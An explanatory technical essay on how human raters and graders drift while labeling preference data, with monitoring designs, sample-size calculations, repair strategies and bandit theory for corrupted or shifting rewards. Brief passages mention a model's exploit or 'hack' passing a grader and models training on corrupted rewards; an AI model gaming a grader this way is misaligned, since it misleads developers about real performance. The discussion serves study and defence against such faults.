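A reward model fitted to human preference labels can go wrong because the raters changed during labeling. Raters get tired, shift their criteria, receive new instructions or stop paying attention, and each of these leaves a different pattern in the data.

A tired rater might start to favor whichever answer appears first. Suppose a rater picks the first answer 50% of the time at the start of each session and 58% at the end, and recovers overnight. An hourly plot of that rate would show a ramp that restarts each morning, while a daily plot would show a flat line at 54%. *Problems in Stabilizing the Judgment Process* (Quellmalz, 1980) makes a similar distinction for writing tests, between drift within a scoring session and different standards in different sessions.

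Raters' criteria are more likely to shift over weeks, so the labels change more gradually. Raters who have watched a chatbot improve may stop rewarding correctness and start choosing on style. But they can also choose the longer answer more often without changing their criteria. If more pairs contain two correct answers, length will decide more of the comparisons.

A new guideline or a new workforce shifts preference labels suddenly, but if the company replaces its raters a few at a time, the jumps combine into a gradual drift.

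Careless work comes in bursts. If a share c of the labels are coin flips, a preference rate of p becomes (1 − c) · p + c/2, so when 20% of an afternoon's labels are coin flips, a rate of 70% falls to 66%. A rater who secretly passes the work to a chatbot is harder to spot, because the chatbot's choices may be perfectly consistent. If the rater keeps doing it, the labels show a lasting step instead of a burst.

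### What exam markers do over time

Researchers in educational testing have measured rater drift for decades, by giving markers essays that experts have already marked, or by having several markers score the same essays and fitting a statistical model. The usual choice is the many-facet Rasch model. In the version that Uto (2022), in *A Bayesian many-facet Rasch model with Markov modeling for rater severity drift*, developed, the chance that an essay gets a score of m instead of m − 1 follows

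ln(P(m) / P(m − 1)) = 1.7 · (θⱼ − βᵣₜ − dᵣₘ).

Here θⱼ is the ability of writer j, βᵣₜ is the severity of rater r on day t, and dᵣₘ is how reluctant that rater is to move from m − 1 to m. Uto assumes that each day's severity lies near the previous day's, with a spread estimated separately for each rater. This makes noise in a steady rater's scores less likely to show up as drift in the model's estimates.

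Ten raters scored 134 student essays on a five-point scale over four days, a quarter of the essays each day in random order. Six raters' severity hardly changed. The table shows Uto's severity estimates for the other four, with the average for all ten.

| | Day 1 | Day 2 | Day 3 | Day 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rater 2 | 0.05 | 0.23 | 0.23 | 0.23 |
| Rater 4 | −0.58 | −0.94 | −0.56 | −0.36 |
| Rater 6 | 0.44 | 0.15 | −0.02 | 0.05 |
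| Rater 8 | 0.17 | 0.35 | 0.37 | 0.35 |
| Average of all ten | −0.29 | −0.34 | −0.33 | −0.31 |

Raters 2 and 8 became stricter after the first day and remained so. Rater 6 grew more lenient over three days, which multiplied the odds of giving the higher of two neighbouring scores by 2.2. An essay with a 50% chance of the higher score on Monday would have had a 69% chance on Wednesday. Still, the gap between the strictest and most lenient raters on day 1 was three times as large as rater 6's change. The individual changes nearly cancelled out, and the group's average moved by only 0.05. Ten people over four days are too few to show that such changes usually cancel out.

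*Changes in the severity of marking* (2009), a University of Bristol report, compared markers' scores with those of an expert panel at a series of checks in the marking of England's 2008 writing tests for 14-year-olds. Most changes in severity were not statistically significant. On the shorter writing task, though, experienced markers had become a quarter of a mark more lenient by the fifth check, and new markers half a mark. The two groups had started out 0.4 and 0.9 of a mark too strict, respectively, so the drift brought them closer to the experts. A change detector could have correctly flagged this drift even though the scoring error was shrinking.

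These markers knew which scripts were checks, and that they could lose their jobs over poor results. Their ordinary marking may have drifted more.

Drift can also make raters more alike. Hoskens and Wilson (2001), in *Real-time feedback on rater drift in constructed-response items*, followed essay raters through five periods and found that they drifted towards the mean. The raters' team leaders were receiving feedback on the drift and passing it on, which may have contributed to the convergence.

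Individual raters' severity and consistency were not stable from one exam to the next in a national English exam between 2002 and 2014, according to *The longitudinal stability of rating characteristics in an EFL examination* (2020). The effect on a whole testing programme can still be small. In *Scoring Stability in a Large-Scale Assessment Program* (Palermo, Bunch and Ridge, 2019), essay raters became slightly stricter on some traits and moderately more lenient on others across successive rounds of testing. According to Measurement Inc.'s *A New Study Examines Longitudinal Scoring Stability in a Large-Scale Assessment Program*, this drift changed pupils' final scores by less than one point in total, on scales 432 to 582 points wide.

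These sizes do not carry over directly to preference labels. Severity affects star ratings and other direct scores, but it cancels in a comparison because it shifts both answers equally. Pairwise labels drift when raters change how much weight they give to length, warmth or accuracy, and a severity estimate provides little information about those changes.

### Feedback on a learning agent

In *Pref-GUIDE*, Ji and Chen (2025) argue that the way people rate the same behaviour can change within minutes. They used recordings of 50 people continuously rating software agents from −1 to 1 as the agents learned three simple games, for five minutes in one game and ten in each of the others. Ji and Chen expected people to reward an agent for exploring at first and to penalise the same exploring later, once they wanted it to head for the goal.

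To check this, Ji and Chen used an image model to place clips of similar behaviour close together on a map, then coloured each clip by its rating. Neighbouring clips often had very different ratings, though this was less clear in the bowling game. This fits the idea of drifting criteria, but a person who pressed buttons at random, or whose reactions lagged a second or two behind the game, would produce the same map. The map doesn't show when each rating was given, and they report no effect size for the inconsistency. A better test would show the same clips to the same person in the first minute and again in the ninth.

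Their remedy is to compare ratings only within windows of ten clips, or about five seconds. Each window gives 45 pairs, and a pair counts as a tie if the ratings differ by less than 0.1, which is 5% of the scale. If a person's ratings drift down by a full point over ten minutes, they drift by 0.008 in five seconds, which is far too little to change a comparison. The windows don't correct for a change in criteria, though. If the person favoured exploring early on and heading for the goal later, the reward model would have to fit both sets of comparisons.

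Agents trained on these comparisons did better than those trained on the raw ratings when the feedback was high quality. A version that pooled many people's reward models worked more broadly. The improvement doesn't prove that criteria drifted, because the method also ignores small differences and gets several comparisons out of each rating.

Gebreegziabher, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Stayin' Aligned Over Time*, asked eight people to rate their conversations with chatbots straight away, then to rate 71 of the conversations again after a related event, such as a booking confirmation for a trip the chatbot had helped to plan. Trust ratings changed (p = 0.045), mostly downwards. With eight people and six kinds of rating, this is weak evidence, and the paper calls its findings exploratory. The participants said they had checked other sources or gone back over their options. A repeated label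 can therefore change because the rater has learned something about the answer, as well as because the rater is tired or applying a new standard.

### The rater state hypothesis

Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026), in *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, propose a more specific kind of drift. They suggest that raters who work under sustained stress, or who read a lot of distressing material, may come to prefer answers that comfort the user immediately and without reservation. The paper sets out a hypothesis and a way to test it, and reports no measurements of raters. It makes five predictions:

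1. The longer raters are exposed to distressing content, the more they prefer unconditionally validating answers.
2. Models trained on their labels show this style most on prompts about trauma or loneliness, and least on neutral questions.
3. Models trained with different rater populations and working conditions differ most on emotional prompts and least on neutral ones.
4. On prompts about distress, affected models do more validating for each suggestion of help or coping strategies.
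5. On prompts at the border between a safety refusal and emotional support, affected models lean towards support.

Only the first prediction is about raters, and testing it requires records that companies keep private. The other four are about finished models, and a company could produce much the same pattern by deliberately training its chatbot to be warm with distressed users. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk list this as an alternative explanation.

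The proposed audit would put 200 prompts to each model, 50 in each of four categories, and collect at least five answers per prompt. The pilot would compare three successive versions of the open model Tulu 3 8B. GPT-4o, rather than people, rated the newly generated comparisons used to train it, so the pilot can test whether the measurements work but not whether human fatigue or distress caused any differences between versions. The evidence that labeling work is stressful comes mainly from content moderation, and the paper says direct evidence about preference ranking is limited.

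Under this hypothesis, if a fraction f of labels come from raters in a changed state, and that state raises their chance of choosing a certain kind of answer by δ, the overall preference rate for that kind of answer rises by f · δ. In one of the paper's illustrations, f is 0.2 and δ is 0.15, so a rate of 50% becomes 53%. A reward model that fits the new rate exactly gives the favoured kind of answer 0.12 extra points. Nobody knows how close these values of f and δ are to the real ones.

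### Agreement between raters who drift together

Companies often check labels by measuring how much raters agree. This works well for finding one careless rater, but poorly for finding a change that the whole group shares.

Suppose two raters compare the same 100 pairs of answers, with one long and one short answer in each pair. In January they both choose the long answer in the same 40 pairs, and in June they both choose it in the same 60. They agree on every pair in both months, so their agreement rate doesn't reveal the drift. With noisier raters, agreement can even rise as they drift. If each rater independently chooses the long answer 60% of the time, they agree on 52% of pairs (0.6² + 0.4²). If both drift to 70%, they agree on 58%.

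Correlations have the same weakness. In a 2005 review of marking reliability, Meadows and Billington cite research showing that raters' scores can correlate perfectly while the raters differ systematically. They also describe a study of school coursework in which pairs of moderators correlated at 0.87 to 0.97 in English and 0.91 to 0.97 in mathematics, yet re-marking would have changed the grades of about 20% of the candidates.

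Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk point out that testing the reward model on held-out labels doesn't help detect drift if the same raters supplied both the held-out and the training labels. The model learned from drifted labels, so it will predict the drifted held-out labels well.

Collecting more labels from the same group helps less than one might expect. If n labels made under shared conditions have a correlation of ρ with each other, they carry as much information as

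n / (1 + (n − 1) · ρ)

independent labels. With n = 100 and ρ = 0.1, that is 100/10.9, or about 9. With 1,000 labels it is 9.9, and no number of labels takes it past 10. For a preference rate near 50%, the standard error is then about 16 percentage points, where 100 independent labels would give 5. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk use 0.1 as an illustration and say that the correlation among preference raters has not been measured directly.

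The formula describes uncertainty but doesn't correct a shift that all the raters share. If a new policy makes every rater five percentage points more likely to choose the longer answer, the expected rate rises from 50% to 55%. Collecting more labels, even independent ones, would only make the estimate of 55% more precise.

A drift can be harmful even if it produces little correlation between labels. By the same formula, if a group's preference rate varied around 50% from month to month with a standard deviation of five points, labels from the same month would have a correlation of only 0.01, which a team could easily dismiss.

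### A monitoring design

To detect shared drift, a company has to ask its raters old questions again. It needs two kinds of repeated pair.

In a hidden repeat, a rater judges the same pair again days or weeks later, with the answers in the opposite order. This shows whether the rater's judgement has changed. Raters shouldn't be able to recognise the repeats, since the English markers' results might have been different if the markers hadn't known about the checks.

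Shared pairs are a fixed set that the current raters judge in every period. They also reveal shifts caused by a change of workforce, which hidden repeats miss because new raters have no old labels. They serve the same purpose as an anchor set for an automated judge. *The Effect of Year-to-Year Rater Variation on IRT Linking* describes a precedent in state exams, where rescoring the first year's test made it possible to adjust the second year's results for changes in the raters. If experts have also labelled some of the shared pairs against the written guideline, the team can tell whether raters are moving towards the intended standard or away from it.

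The team should choose both kinds of pair at random, because choosing them by their old scores can distort the test for drift. Donoghue and Sgammato (2025), in *Using Ordinal Rescore Measures to Monitor Rater Drift*, give an example in which responses get a 1 or a 2 on rescoring with equal probability, whatever they got before. If 90 of the 100 rescored responses had a 2 the first time, the average falls from 1.9 to 1.5, and the usual paired test indicates that the raters have become much stricter. If 80 of the 100 had a 1 the first time, the same test indicates that the raters have become more lenient.

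Preference labels can also appear to drift when nothing has changed. If a rater has a 60% chance of choosing the long answer in each pair, and is shown again 100 pairs in which they chose it, they will choose it about 60 times. This looks like a fall of 40 percentage points. Donoghue and Sgammato solve this by comparing the later scores with second scores from the original period, separately for each value of the first score.

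Each label also needs a timestamp, a pseudonymous rater identifier, the guideline version, the order of the answers and the time since the rater's session began. With these, an analyst can adapt Uto's model to comparisons. Severity would cancel, so the terms that change over time have to apply to a feature such as length:

log-odds that rater k prefers i to j in period t = (qᵢ − qⱼ) + (wₖ + vₜ + uₖₜ) · (fᵢ − fⱼ).

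As before, q is an answer's quality and f is the feature. The rater's usual taste for the feature is wₖ, the drift shared by all raters is vₜ, and the rater's own departure from that drift is uₖₜ. The analyst sets v to zero in the first period and makes the uₖₜ average zero in every period, so that vₜ includes any movement the raters share. For example, f could be length in hundreds of words, and two equally good answers could differ by 300 words. If vₜ then rises from 0 to 0.1, a rater with no previous taste for length goes from choosing the longer answer 50% of the time to choosing it 57% of the time.

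Shared pairs make vₜ measurable. If every period had only new pairs, a growing preference for long answers would look the same as an improvement in the long answers.

### How many labels it takes

Suppose the team wants an 80% chance of detecting a rise in a preference rate from 50% to 55%, with a 5% risk of a false alarm. With new pairs and independent labels, each period needs

7.85 · (0.50 · 0.50 + 0.55 · 0.45) / 0.05² ≈ 1,560 labels,

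where 7.85 comes from the chosen power and false-alarm risk. With the same pairs in both periods, only the pairs whose verdict changes matter. If a share s of verdicts change in either direction, and the net change is d, the number of pairs is about 7.85 · s/d².

| Design | Labels per period |
|---|---|
| New pairs, independent labels | 1,560 |
| New pairs, 20 labels per rater with a correlation of 0.05 | 3,050 |
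| Same pairs, 30% of verdicts change | 940 |
| Same pairs, 20% of verdicts change | 630 |

At 200 comparisons a day, 630 labels a month take about three person-days. The team should spread them over many raters, because labels from the same person are correlated and the two lower rows assume independence.

Later periods should always be compared with the first. If a shift of five points builds up evenly over a year, neighbouring months differ by only 0.4 points, and detecting that difference would take about 90,000 pairs a month if 20% of verdicts change. A team that tests every month also needs a stricter threshold or an e-process to limit false alarms.

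Checking individual raters this closely is impractical. If 5% of a rater's 200 daily comparisons are hidden repeats, collecting 630 repeats takes about three months. A change of 20 points is easier to detect. Even if 30% of verdicts change, about 60 repeats are enough, and collecting them takes six working days.

Public preference datasets rarely allow this kind of analysis. According to Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk, they typically contain the prompt, the answers and the choice, often with a timestamp, but rater identifiers are not reliably available. The datasets usually lack time on task, breaks, workload and earlier exposure to distressing content, and often lack records of who received which tasks. An analyst with timestamps alone might find that the preference for long answers jumped one day, but couldn't tell whether the same raters had changed their minds or different raters had started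 work.

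## What a wrong diagnosis costs

A team that finds corrupted scores has to repair both the data and any model trained on them. The right repair depends on whether the corruption was sudden or gradual, and a repair meant for the other kind can throw away good data or leave most of the corruption in place.

### Repairs for a spike, a step and a ramp

After a spike, the team drops the false scores or gives them less weight. One bad batch rarely changes a model much, so training can continue.

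After sudden corruption, the team finds out when it began, fixes the grader and goes back to the last checkpoint before that date, much as OpenAI went back to the previous version of GPT-4o.

When corruption is gradual, no checkpoint near the alarm is clean, because the model has been training on slightly corrupted scores for some time. The team can relabel a sample of answers from each period to a single standard, estimate how far the grader had drifted by each date, correct the other scores and refit the reward model. Subtracting an offset is enough if only the overall level of the scores drifted. If the grader started giving higher scores to long answers, the ranking of the answers has changed too, and the team needs new labels to restore it.

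| Fault | Drop extreme scores | Return to a checkpoint | Relabel and refit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spike | works | discards good training | works, but costs more than necessary |
| Step | leaves most of the corruption | works once the grader is fixed | corrects the data, but a smooth correction leaves errors near the change |
| Ramp | misses the early drift | keeps some of the corruption | works if the new labels cover every period |

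Suppose a team mistakes a lasting upward step of 1 sd for a series of spikes and drops every score more than 3 sd from the old baseline. This removes only 2.3% of the corrupted scores, and the rest are still 0.94 sd too high on average.

A team that mistakes a ramp for a step restarts from a checkpoint that is already corrupt. On the earlier ramp of 0.025 sd per observation, the CUSUM dated the start about 20 observations too late. A model saved at that date has already trained on about 5 of the 20 sd of error that accumulate before the alarm. If nobody has fixed the grader, the drift also continues after the restart.

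Treating a sudden change as gradual damages good scores. Suppose a grader's scores jump by 0.2 halfway through a year and the team corrects them by subtracting a straight-line trend. The best-fitting line is at 0.1 when the jump happens, so the correction takes 0.1 off correct scores just before the jump and leaves 0.1 of the error in those just after it.

Removing outliers before looking for changes can also hide a real change. *Offline Change Detection under Contamination* (2022) raises this objection to an earlier method that first finds the shortest interval containing most of the data. If a window holds 90 scores from before a large step and 10 from after it, a filter that keeps the most tightly packed 90% deletes the only evidence of the step. *Adversarially robust change point detection* (2021) notes that an adversary can create false change points or cancel out real ones, and that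 detection may be impossible if half the observations are contaminated.

### Rare successes that look like spikes

When a model first solves a hard problem, its one pass among 16 answers lies 3.9 sd above the group's mean, just like the lone hack in the earlier example. A rule that drops scores more than 3 sd from the mean would delete that pass. The remaining answers would all have the same score, so the model would learn nothing from them. If two answers passed, the rule would keep both, because each would lie only 2.6 sd above the mean. But for a problem that the model solves 1% of the time, 93% of the groups with any success have exactly one, so the rule would discard almost all the useful training on that problem.

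Chen and colleagues' method predicts rewards from similar situations. It sets the ends of the reward range at the 1st and 99th percentiles of the last 20 epochs, or rounds of data collection, so that extreme false rewards can't stretch the range. But a new, genuine reward that appears in fewer than 1% of samples also falls outside it. Chen and colleagues note that keeping samples for too long slows training when the rewards shift.

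A reward predictor trained with the usual loss also tends to predict the most common reward in unfamiliar situations, so it can overlook a rare reward that is better than any seen before. Chen and colleagues increase the loss as the predicted reward gets further from the observed one, up to double when the error spans the whole range of rewards.

Grading an answer again is often a better way to tell whether its score is wrong than looking at the size of the score. If the test server timed out the first time, the second result will probably be different, while a correct program will pass again. An exploit may also pass again, so someone still has to read the answer.

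### Ignoring a change or following it

The repairs so far assume that the grader changed and the intended standard stayed the same, but what people want can also change. For example, raters might start preferring shorter answers. Training should ignore that change if it happened because the raters are tired, but follow it if it happened because users now read the answers on their phones.

The two cases can produce identical scores, just as a better model and a more lenient grader can. Anchors can show that raters now judge old answers differently, but not which judgement the developer should use. If people's wishes have changed, the trusted labels are out of date too.

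The choice determines which labels to trust. Suppose a team wants to estimate what people want now, and the true value rises by s with each label. Like the moving baseline described earlier, the average of the last w labels lags behind, here by about sw/2. Noise adds a variance of sd²/w, which gives

squared error = s²w²/4 + sd²/w.

A longer window reduces the noise but increases the lag. Setting the derivative to zero gives the best length:

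w = (2 · sd² / s²)^(1/3).

At a drift of s = 0.0025 sd per label, the best window is about 68 labels, and the root-mean-square error is 0.15 sd. The error rises to 0.32 sd with 10 labels, mostly from noise, and to 0.26 sd with 200, mostly from lag. If the drift is ten times slower, the best window is 4.6 times longer.

Now suppose the same ramp comes from the grader, while what people want stays the same. After 400 labels the ramp has reached 1 sd, so the most recent labels are the worst to use. The table gives the typical error in sd.

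| Labels averaged | What people want has moved | The grader has moved |
|---|---|---|
| Last 68 | 0.15 | 0.92 |
| All 400 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| First 68 | 0.92 | 0.15 |

Using all the labels avoids the largest error but is never a good choice here. A better precaution is to keep every label with its date, so the team can refit the reward model for either diagnosis once it knows more.

When the true value is fixed and a few labels are outliers, a different estimate works better. Suppose 8 of the 400 labels, scattered at random, are 10 sd too high and the rest are correct apart from noise. The typical error is 0.21 sd for the plain average and 0.28 sd for the average of the last 68 labels. Dropping the highest and lowest 5% and averaging the other 360 reduces it to about 0.06 sd. On the ramp, this trimmed average would do no better than the plain one, because trimming equally from both ends leaves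 the average near the middle.

### A fixed truth and a corruption budget

Theorists have studied both cases using the multi-armed bandit, in which a learner repeatedly chooses one of K options, called arms, and observes only that arm's reward. Lykouris, Mirrokni and Paes Leme (2018), in *Stochastic bandits robust to adversarial corruptions*, assume that the truth is fixed. Each arm has an unchanging distribution of rewards between 0 and 1, and an adversary may alter the rewards. If r is the original reward and r̃ the altered one, the corruption budget C limits the total change over T rounds:

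Σₜ maxₐ |r̃ₜ(a) − rₜ(a)| ≤ C.

A small amount of corruption can do great harm if it comes early. One standard algorithm tries all the arms in turn and permanently drops any arm whose average is clearly lower than another's. An adversary can make it drop the best arm by corrupting only about the first log T rounds.

If C is known, a wider margin of error prevents this. For an arm that the algorithm has tried n times, Lykouris and colleagues add C/n to the margin. With C = 20, this adds 0.2 after 100 tries and 0.02 after 1,000. With probability 1 − δ, the regret is then at most of the order of

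Σ over worse arms a of (log(KT/δ) + C) / Δ(a),

where Δ(a) is the gap between the average rewards of the best arm and arm a. The learner pays for this caution even if no corruption occurs. *Towards Robust Model-Based Reinforcement Learning Against Adversarial Corruption* (2024) describes the same trade-off in reinforcement learning, where tolerating more corruption weakens the guarantee.

When C is unknown, Lykouris and colleagues run about log T copies of the algorithm and use each copy about half as often as the one before. A copy that runs in only one round in 32 receives about 0.6 of a total corruption of 20. It learns slowly but makes more reliable decisions, and when it drops an arm, the faster copies must drop it too. The regret bound becomes

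Σ over worse arms a of [(K · C · log(KT/δ) + log T) / Δ(a)] · log(KT/δ),

up to a constant. *Better Algorithms for Stochastic Bandits with Adversarial Corruptions* (2019) presents a later algorithm that also needs no advance knowledge of C.

Some loss proportional to the amount of corruption, C, is unavoidable. If one arm always gives a reward of 1 and the other always gives 0, an adversary can make them look identical for the first C rounds. The learner can only guess during those rounds, so it loses C/2 on average.

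That loss is measured in the original rewards. Some papers, including *Adversarially Robust Multi-Armed Bandit Algorithm with Variance-Dependent Regret Bounds* (2022), measure it in the altered rewards instead, so the learner in the example loses nothing while the arms look identical. A developer with a faulty grader cares about the original rewards, so this choice can make a guarantee look stronger than it is for them. For example, *Data- and Variance-dependent Regret Bounds for Online Tabular MDPs* (2026) gives a bound for reinforcement learning of the order of U + √(U · C) plus smaller terms, where U is the main part of the bound without corruption. For large C this is much less than C/2, so the bound can't apply to the original rewards in the two-arm example.

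### A moving truth and a variation budget

Besbes, Gur and Zeevi (2014), in *Optimal Exploration-Exploitation in a Multi-Armed-Bandit Problem with Non-stationary Rewards*, let the true average rewards change. They compare the learner with an oracle that picks the best arm in every round, and they limit the total movement of the averages μ:

Σₜ maxₐ |μₜ₊₁(a) − μₜ(a)| ≤ V.

Up to a factor that depends only weakly on the number of arms, the lowest worst-case regret that any learner can guarantee is of the order of

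(K · V)^(1/3) · T^(2/3).

The exponents come from an argument about how fast a learner can notice a change. Suppose the T rounds are split into batches of length L, and in each batch one randomly chosen arm is better by about 1/√L. That lead is too small for the learner to find the arm reliably before the batch ends, so the learner loses about √L per batch, or T/√L in total. Each batch uses about 1/√L of the variation budget V, so all T/L batches use about T/L^(3/2). Setting this equal to V gives L = (T/V)^(2/3) and a total loss of about V^(1/3) · T^(2/3).

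Their algorithm discards everything it has learned and restarts at intervals of about this length. For two arms, T = 10,000 rounds and a total drift of V = 3, it restarts about every 250 rounds. The average drift per round is V/T, so the restart length depends on drift speed in the same way as the best averaging window does.

Garivier and Moulines (2008), in *On Upper-Confidence Bound Policies for Non-Stationary Bandit Problems*, assume that the averages stay constant except at a limited number of switches, Υ. They start from UCB, an algorithm that adds a margin to each arm's average, larger for arms it has tried less often, and picks the arm with the highest total. One of their versions uses only a window of recent rewards, and another gives older rewards less weight. If the learner knows Υ and the number of rounds, T, in advance, the windowed version has regret of the order of √(Υ · T ·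 log T), and no algorithm can guarantee less than the order of √T. For rewards between 0 and 1, 10,000 rounds and two switches, their formula gives a window of about 430 rounds.

Ordinary UCB has low regret, of order log T, when the reward distributions don't change. It achieves this by rarely trying the arms that seem worse, so it may not detect when one of them becomes the best. Garivier and Moulines prove that its regret can then reach order T/log T. More generally, learners with lower regret under fixed distributions have higher worst-case regret when the distributions change.

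In one of the paper's simulations, an arm's chance of paying out rose from 40% to 90% and fell back 2,000 rounds later. Ordinary UCB switched to that arm quickly after the rise but took a very long time to return to the previous best arm after the fall. The windowed and discounted versions adapted much faster. They also kept up when rewards changed in a smooth cycle, although the theory covers only abrupt switches.

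The same change can be large by one of these measures and small by another. Each row below describes a change in one arm over 10,000 rounds.

| Change | Corruption, if the truth is fixed | Variation, if the truth moves | Switches, if the truth moves |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 separate spikes of size 1 | 20 | 40 | 40 |
| Step of 0.2 halfway through | 1,000 | 0.2 | 1 |
| Even ramp from 0 to 0.2 | 1,000 | 0.2 | about 10,000 |

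A corruption budget therefore suits spikes. For a lasting step or ramp, the budget C grows in proportion to the number of rounds, and so does the regret bound. A variation budget suits steps and ramps, but only if the learner should follow them. An algorithm designed to track real changes in what people want will follow a lasting grader fault just as quickly.

### Algorithms that cover more than one case

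Setting a window or a restart length requires some idea of how much the true values will change. *Non-stationary Reinforcement Learning without Prior Knowledge* (2021) removes this requirement with a method called MASTER, which converts an algorithm that works well when little changes into one with optimal regret however much the rewards change.

This guarantee may have little practical value. *Is Prior-Free Black-Box Non-Stationary Reinforcement Learning Feasible?* (Gerogiannis, 2024) proves that MASTER's test for change never triggers over practical numbers of rounds, so the method performs much like one that restarts at random. Its regret bound also stays above the worst possible regret until the number of rounds is unreasonably large. In simulated bandits with abrupt changes, algorithms that restarted when a change detector triggered consistently did better than MASTER.

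Treating corruption as a change in the true rewards gives a weak guarantee. *A Model Selection Approach for Corruption Robust Reinforcement Learning* (2021) shows that the bound for changing rewards is then √T + C^(1/3) · T^(2/3). With C = 20, T = 10,000 and constants left out, the second term is about 1,260, while a term proportional to C would be 20.

*Nonstationary Stochastic Multiarmed Bandits* (Wei and Srivastava, 2021) comes closer to handling drift and outliers together. It shows that periodic resets, a sliding window and discounting can all achieve the best possible order of regret under a variation budget, and it gives versions that tolerate rewards with frequent extreme values. Those values are random, however, whereas an adversary with a corruption budget chooses which rewards to alter. An algorithm that handled both drift and deliberate corruption would still have to separate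 them by size or duration, so it could mistake a permanent change in the grader for a change in what people want.

### Preference training that favours recent labels

Ordinary preference training gives labels from last year the same weight as labels from last week. Son, Bankes and colleagues (2024), in *Right Now, Wrong Then*, assume that rewards change over time and that the latest preferences are the right ones. Their method, NS-DPO, adds a discount γ to the DPO loss:

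loss = −Σᵢ γ^(T − tᵢ − 1) · log σ(mᵢ),

where T is the current time step, tᵢ is the date of label i and mᵢ is the lead that the model gives to the chosen answer. At γ = 0.95, a label counts half as much as the newest ones when it is about 14 time steps older.

For a simplified class of models with d features, a theorem bounds the regret at the order of d · √B · n^(−1/4), ignoring logarithmic factors. Here n is the number of labels and B is a known limit on how far the best parameters move in total. If B stays the same, halving the bound takes 16 times as many labels, compared with four times as many at the usual rate for fixed rewards. The theorem also requires labels from every time step.

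Tests of NS-DPO on Llama-2 7B used simulated changes in preference. In one test, one reward model, PairRM, labelled the older pairs of answers and another, ArmoRM, labelled the newer ones. When the change came late and affected most of the pairs, NS-DPO's accuracy in predicting the new preferences was up to about 20 percentage points higher than that of the methods that ignored time. When preferences did not change, it matched ordinary DPO.

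In a test of gradual change, the labels moved from rewarding helpfulness to rewarding safety, and NS-DPO beat DPO by more than 10 points. But under the printed formula for the transition, the labels jump to safety, drift back to helpfulness and then jump to safety again. This is probably a slip, but if the code used the same formula, the change was not purely gradual.

All these tests count the newest labels as correct. But replacing PairRM with ArmoRM is the same kind of change as a provider silently switching judges. If the old judge was right, NS-DPO would look worse than DPO in the same experiment. When the change comes at step 81 of 100, the new labels make up 20% of the data but get about 65% of the weight in NS-DPO at γ = 0.95. NS-DPO therefore follows a recent grader fault much more closely than ordinary training does.

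### Feedback after the agent acts

An assistant that works for one user can sometimes learn directly that the user's wishes have changed. *Learning Personalized Agents from Human Feedback* (Liang, Kruk and colleagues, 2026) studies an agent that keeps a written memory of a user's preferences. The agent can ask a question before acting if a request is unclear, and the user can correct it afterwards. If the memory records that the user likes Coke, but the user now prefers Sprite, a request for a favourite drink still seems clear to the agent, so it brings Coke without asking.

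Without feedback after acting, an agent's expected number of mistakes can provably grow in proportion to the number of requests, even if preferences switch only once. An agent that updates its memory after the first error makes at most about one mistake per switch, so at most about five over 1,000 requests with five switches.

The first half of the result depends on the agent asking questions only when it is unsure. An agent that also asked a check question on a random 5% of requests would discover a switch after about 20 requests on average, without waiting for a correction. The second half assumes that the feedback reveals the right action.

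If users sometimes give wrong corrections, an agent that updates its memory immediately treats a one-off error (a spike) as a lasting change (a step). The agent could wait for two matching corrections in a row before changing its memory. It would ignore a single wrong correction, but make about two mistakes per switch instead of one.
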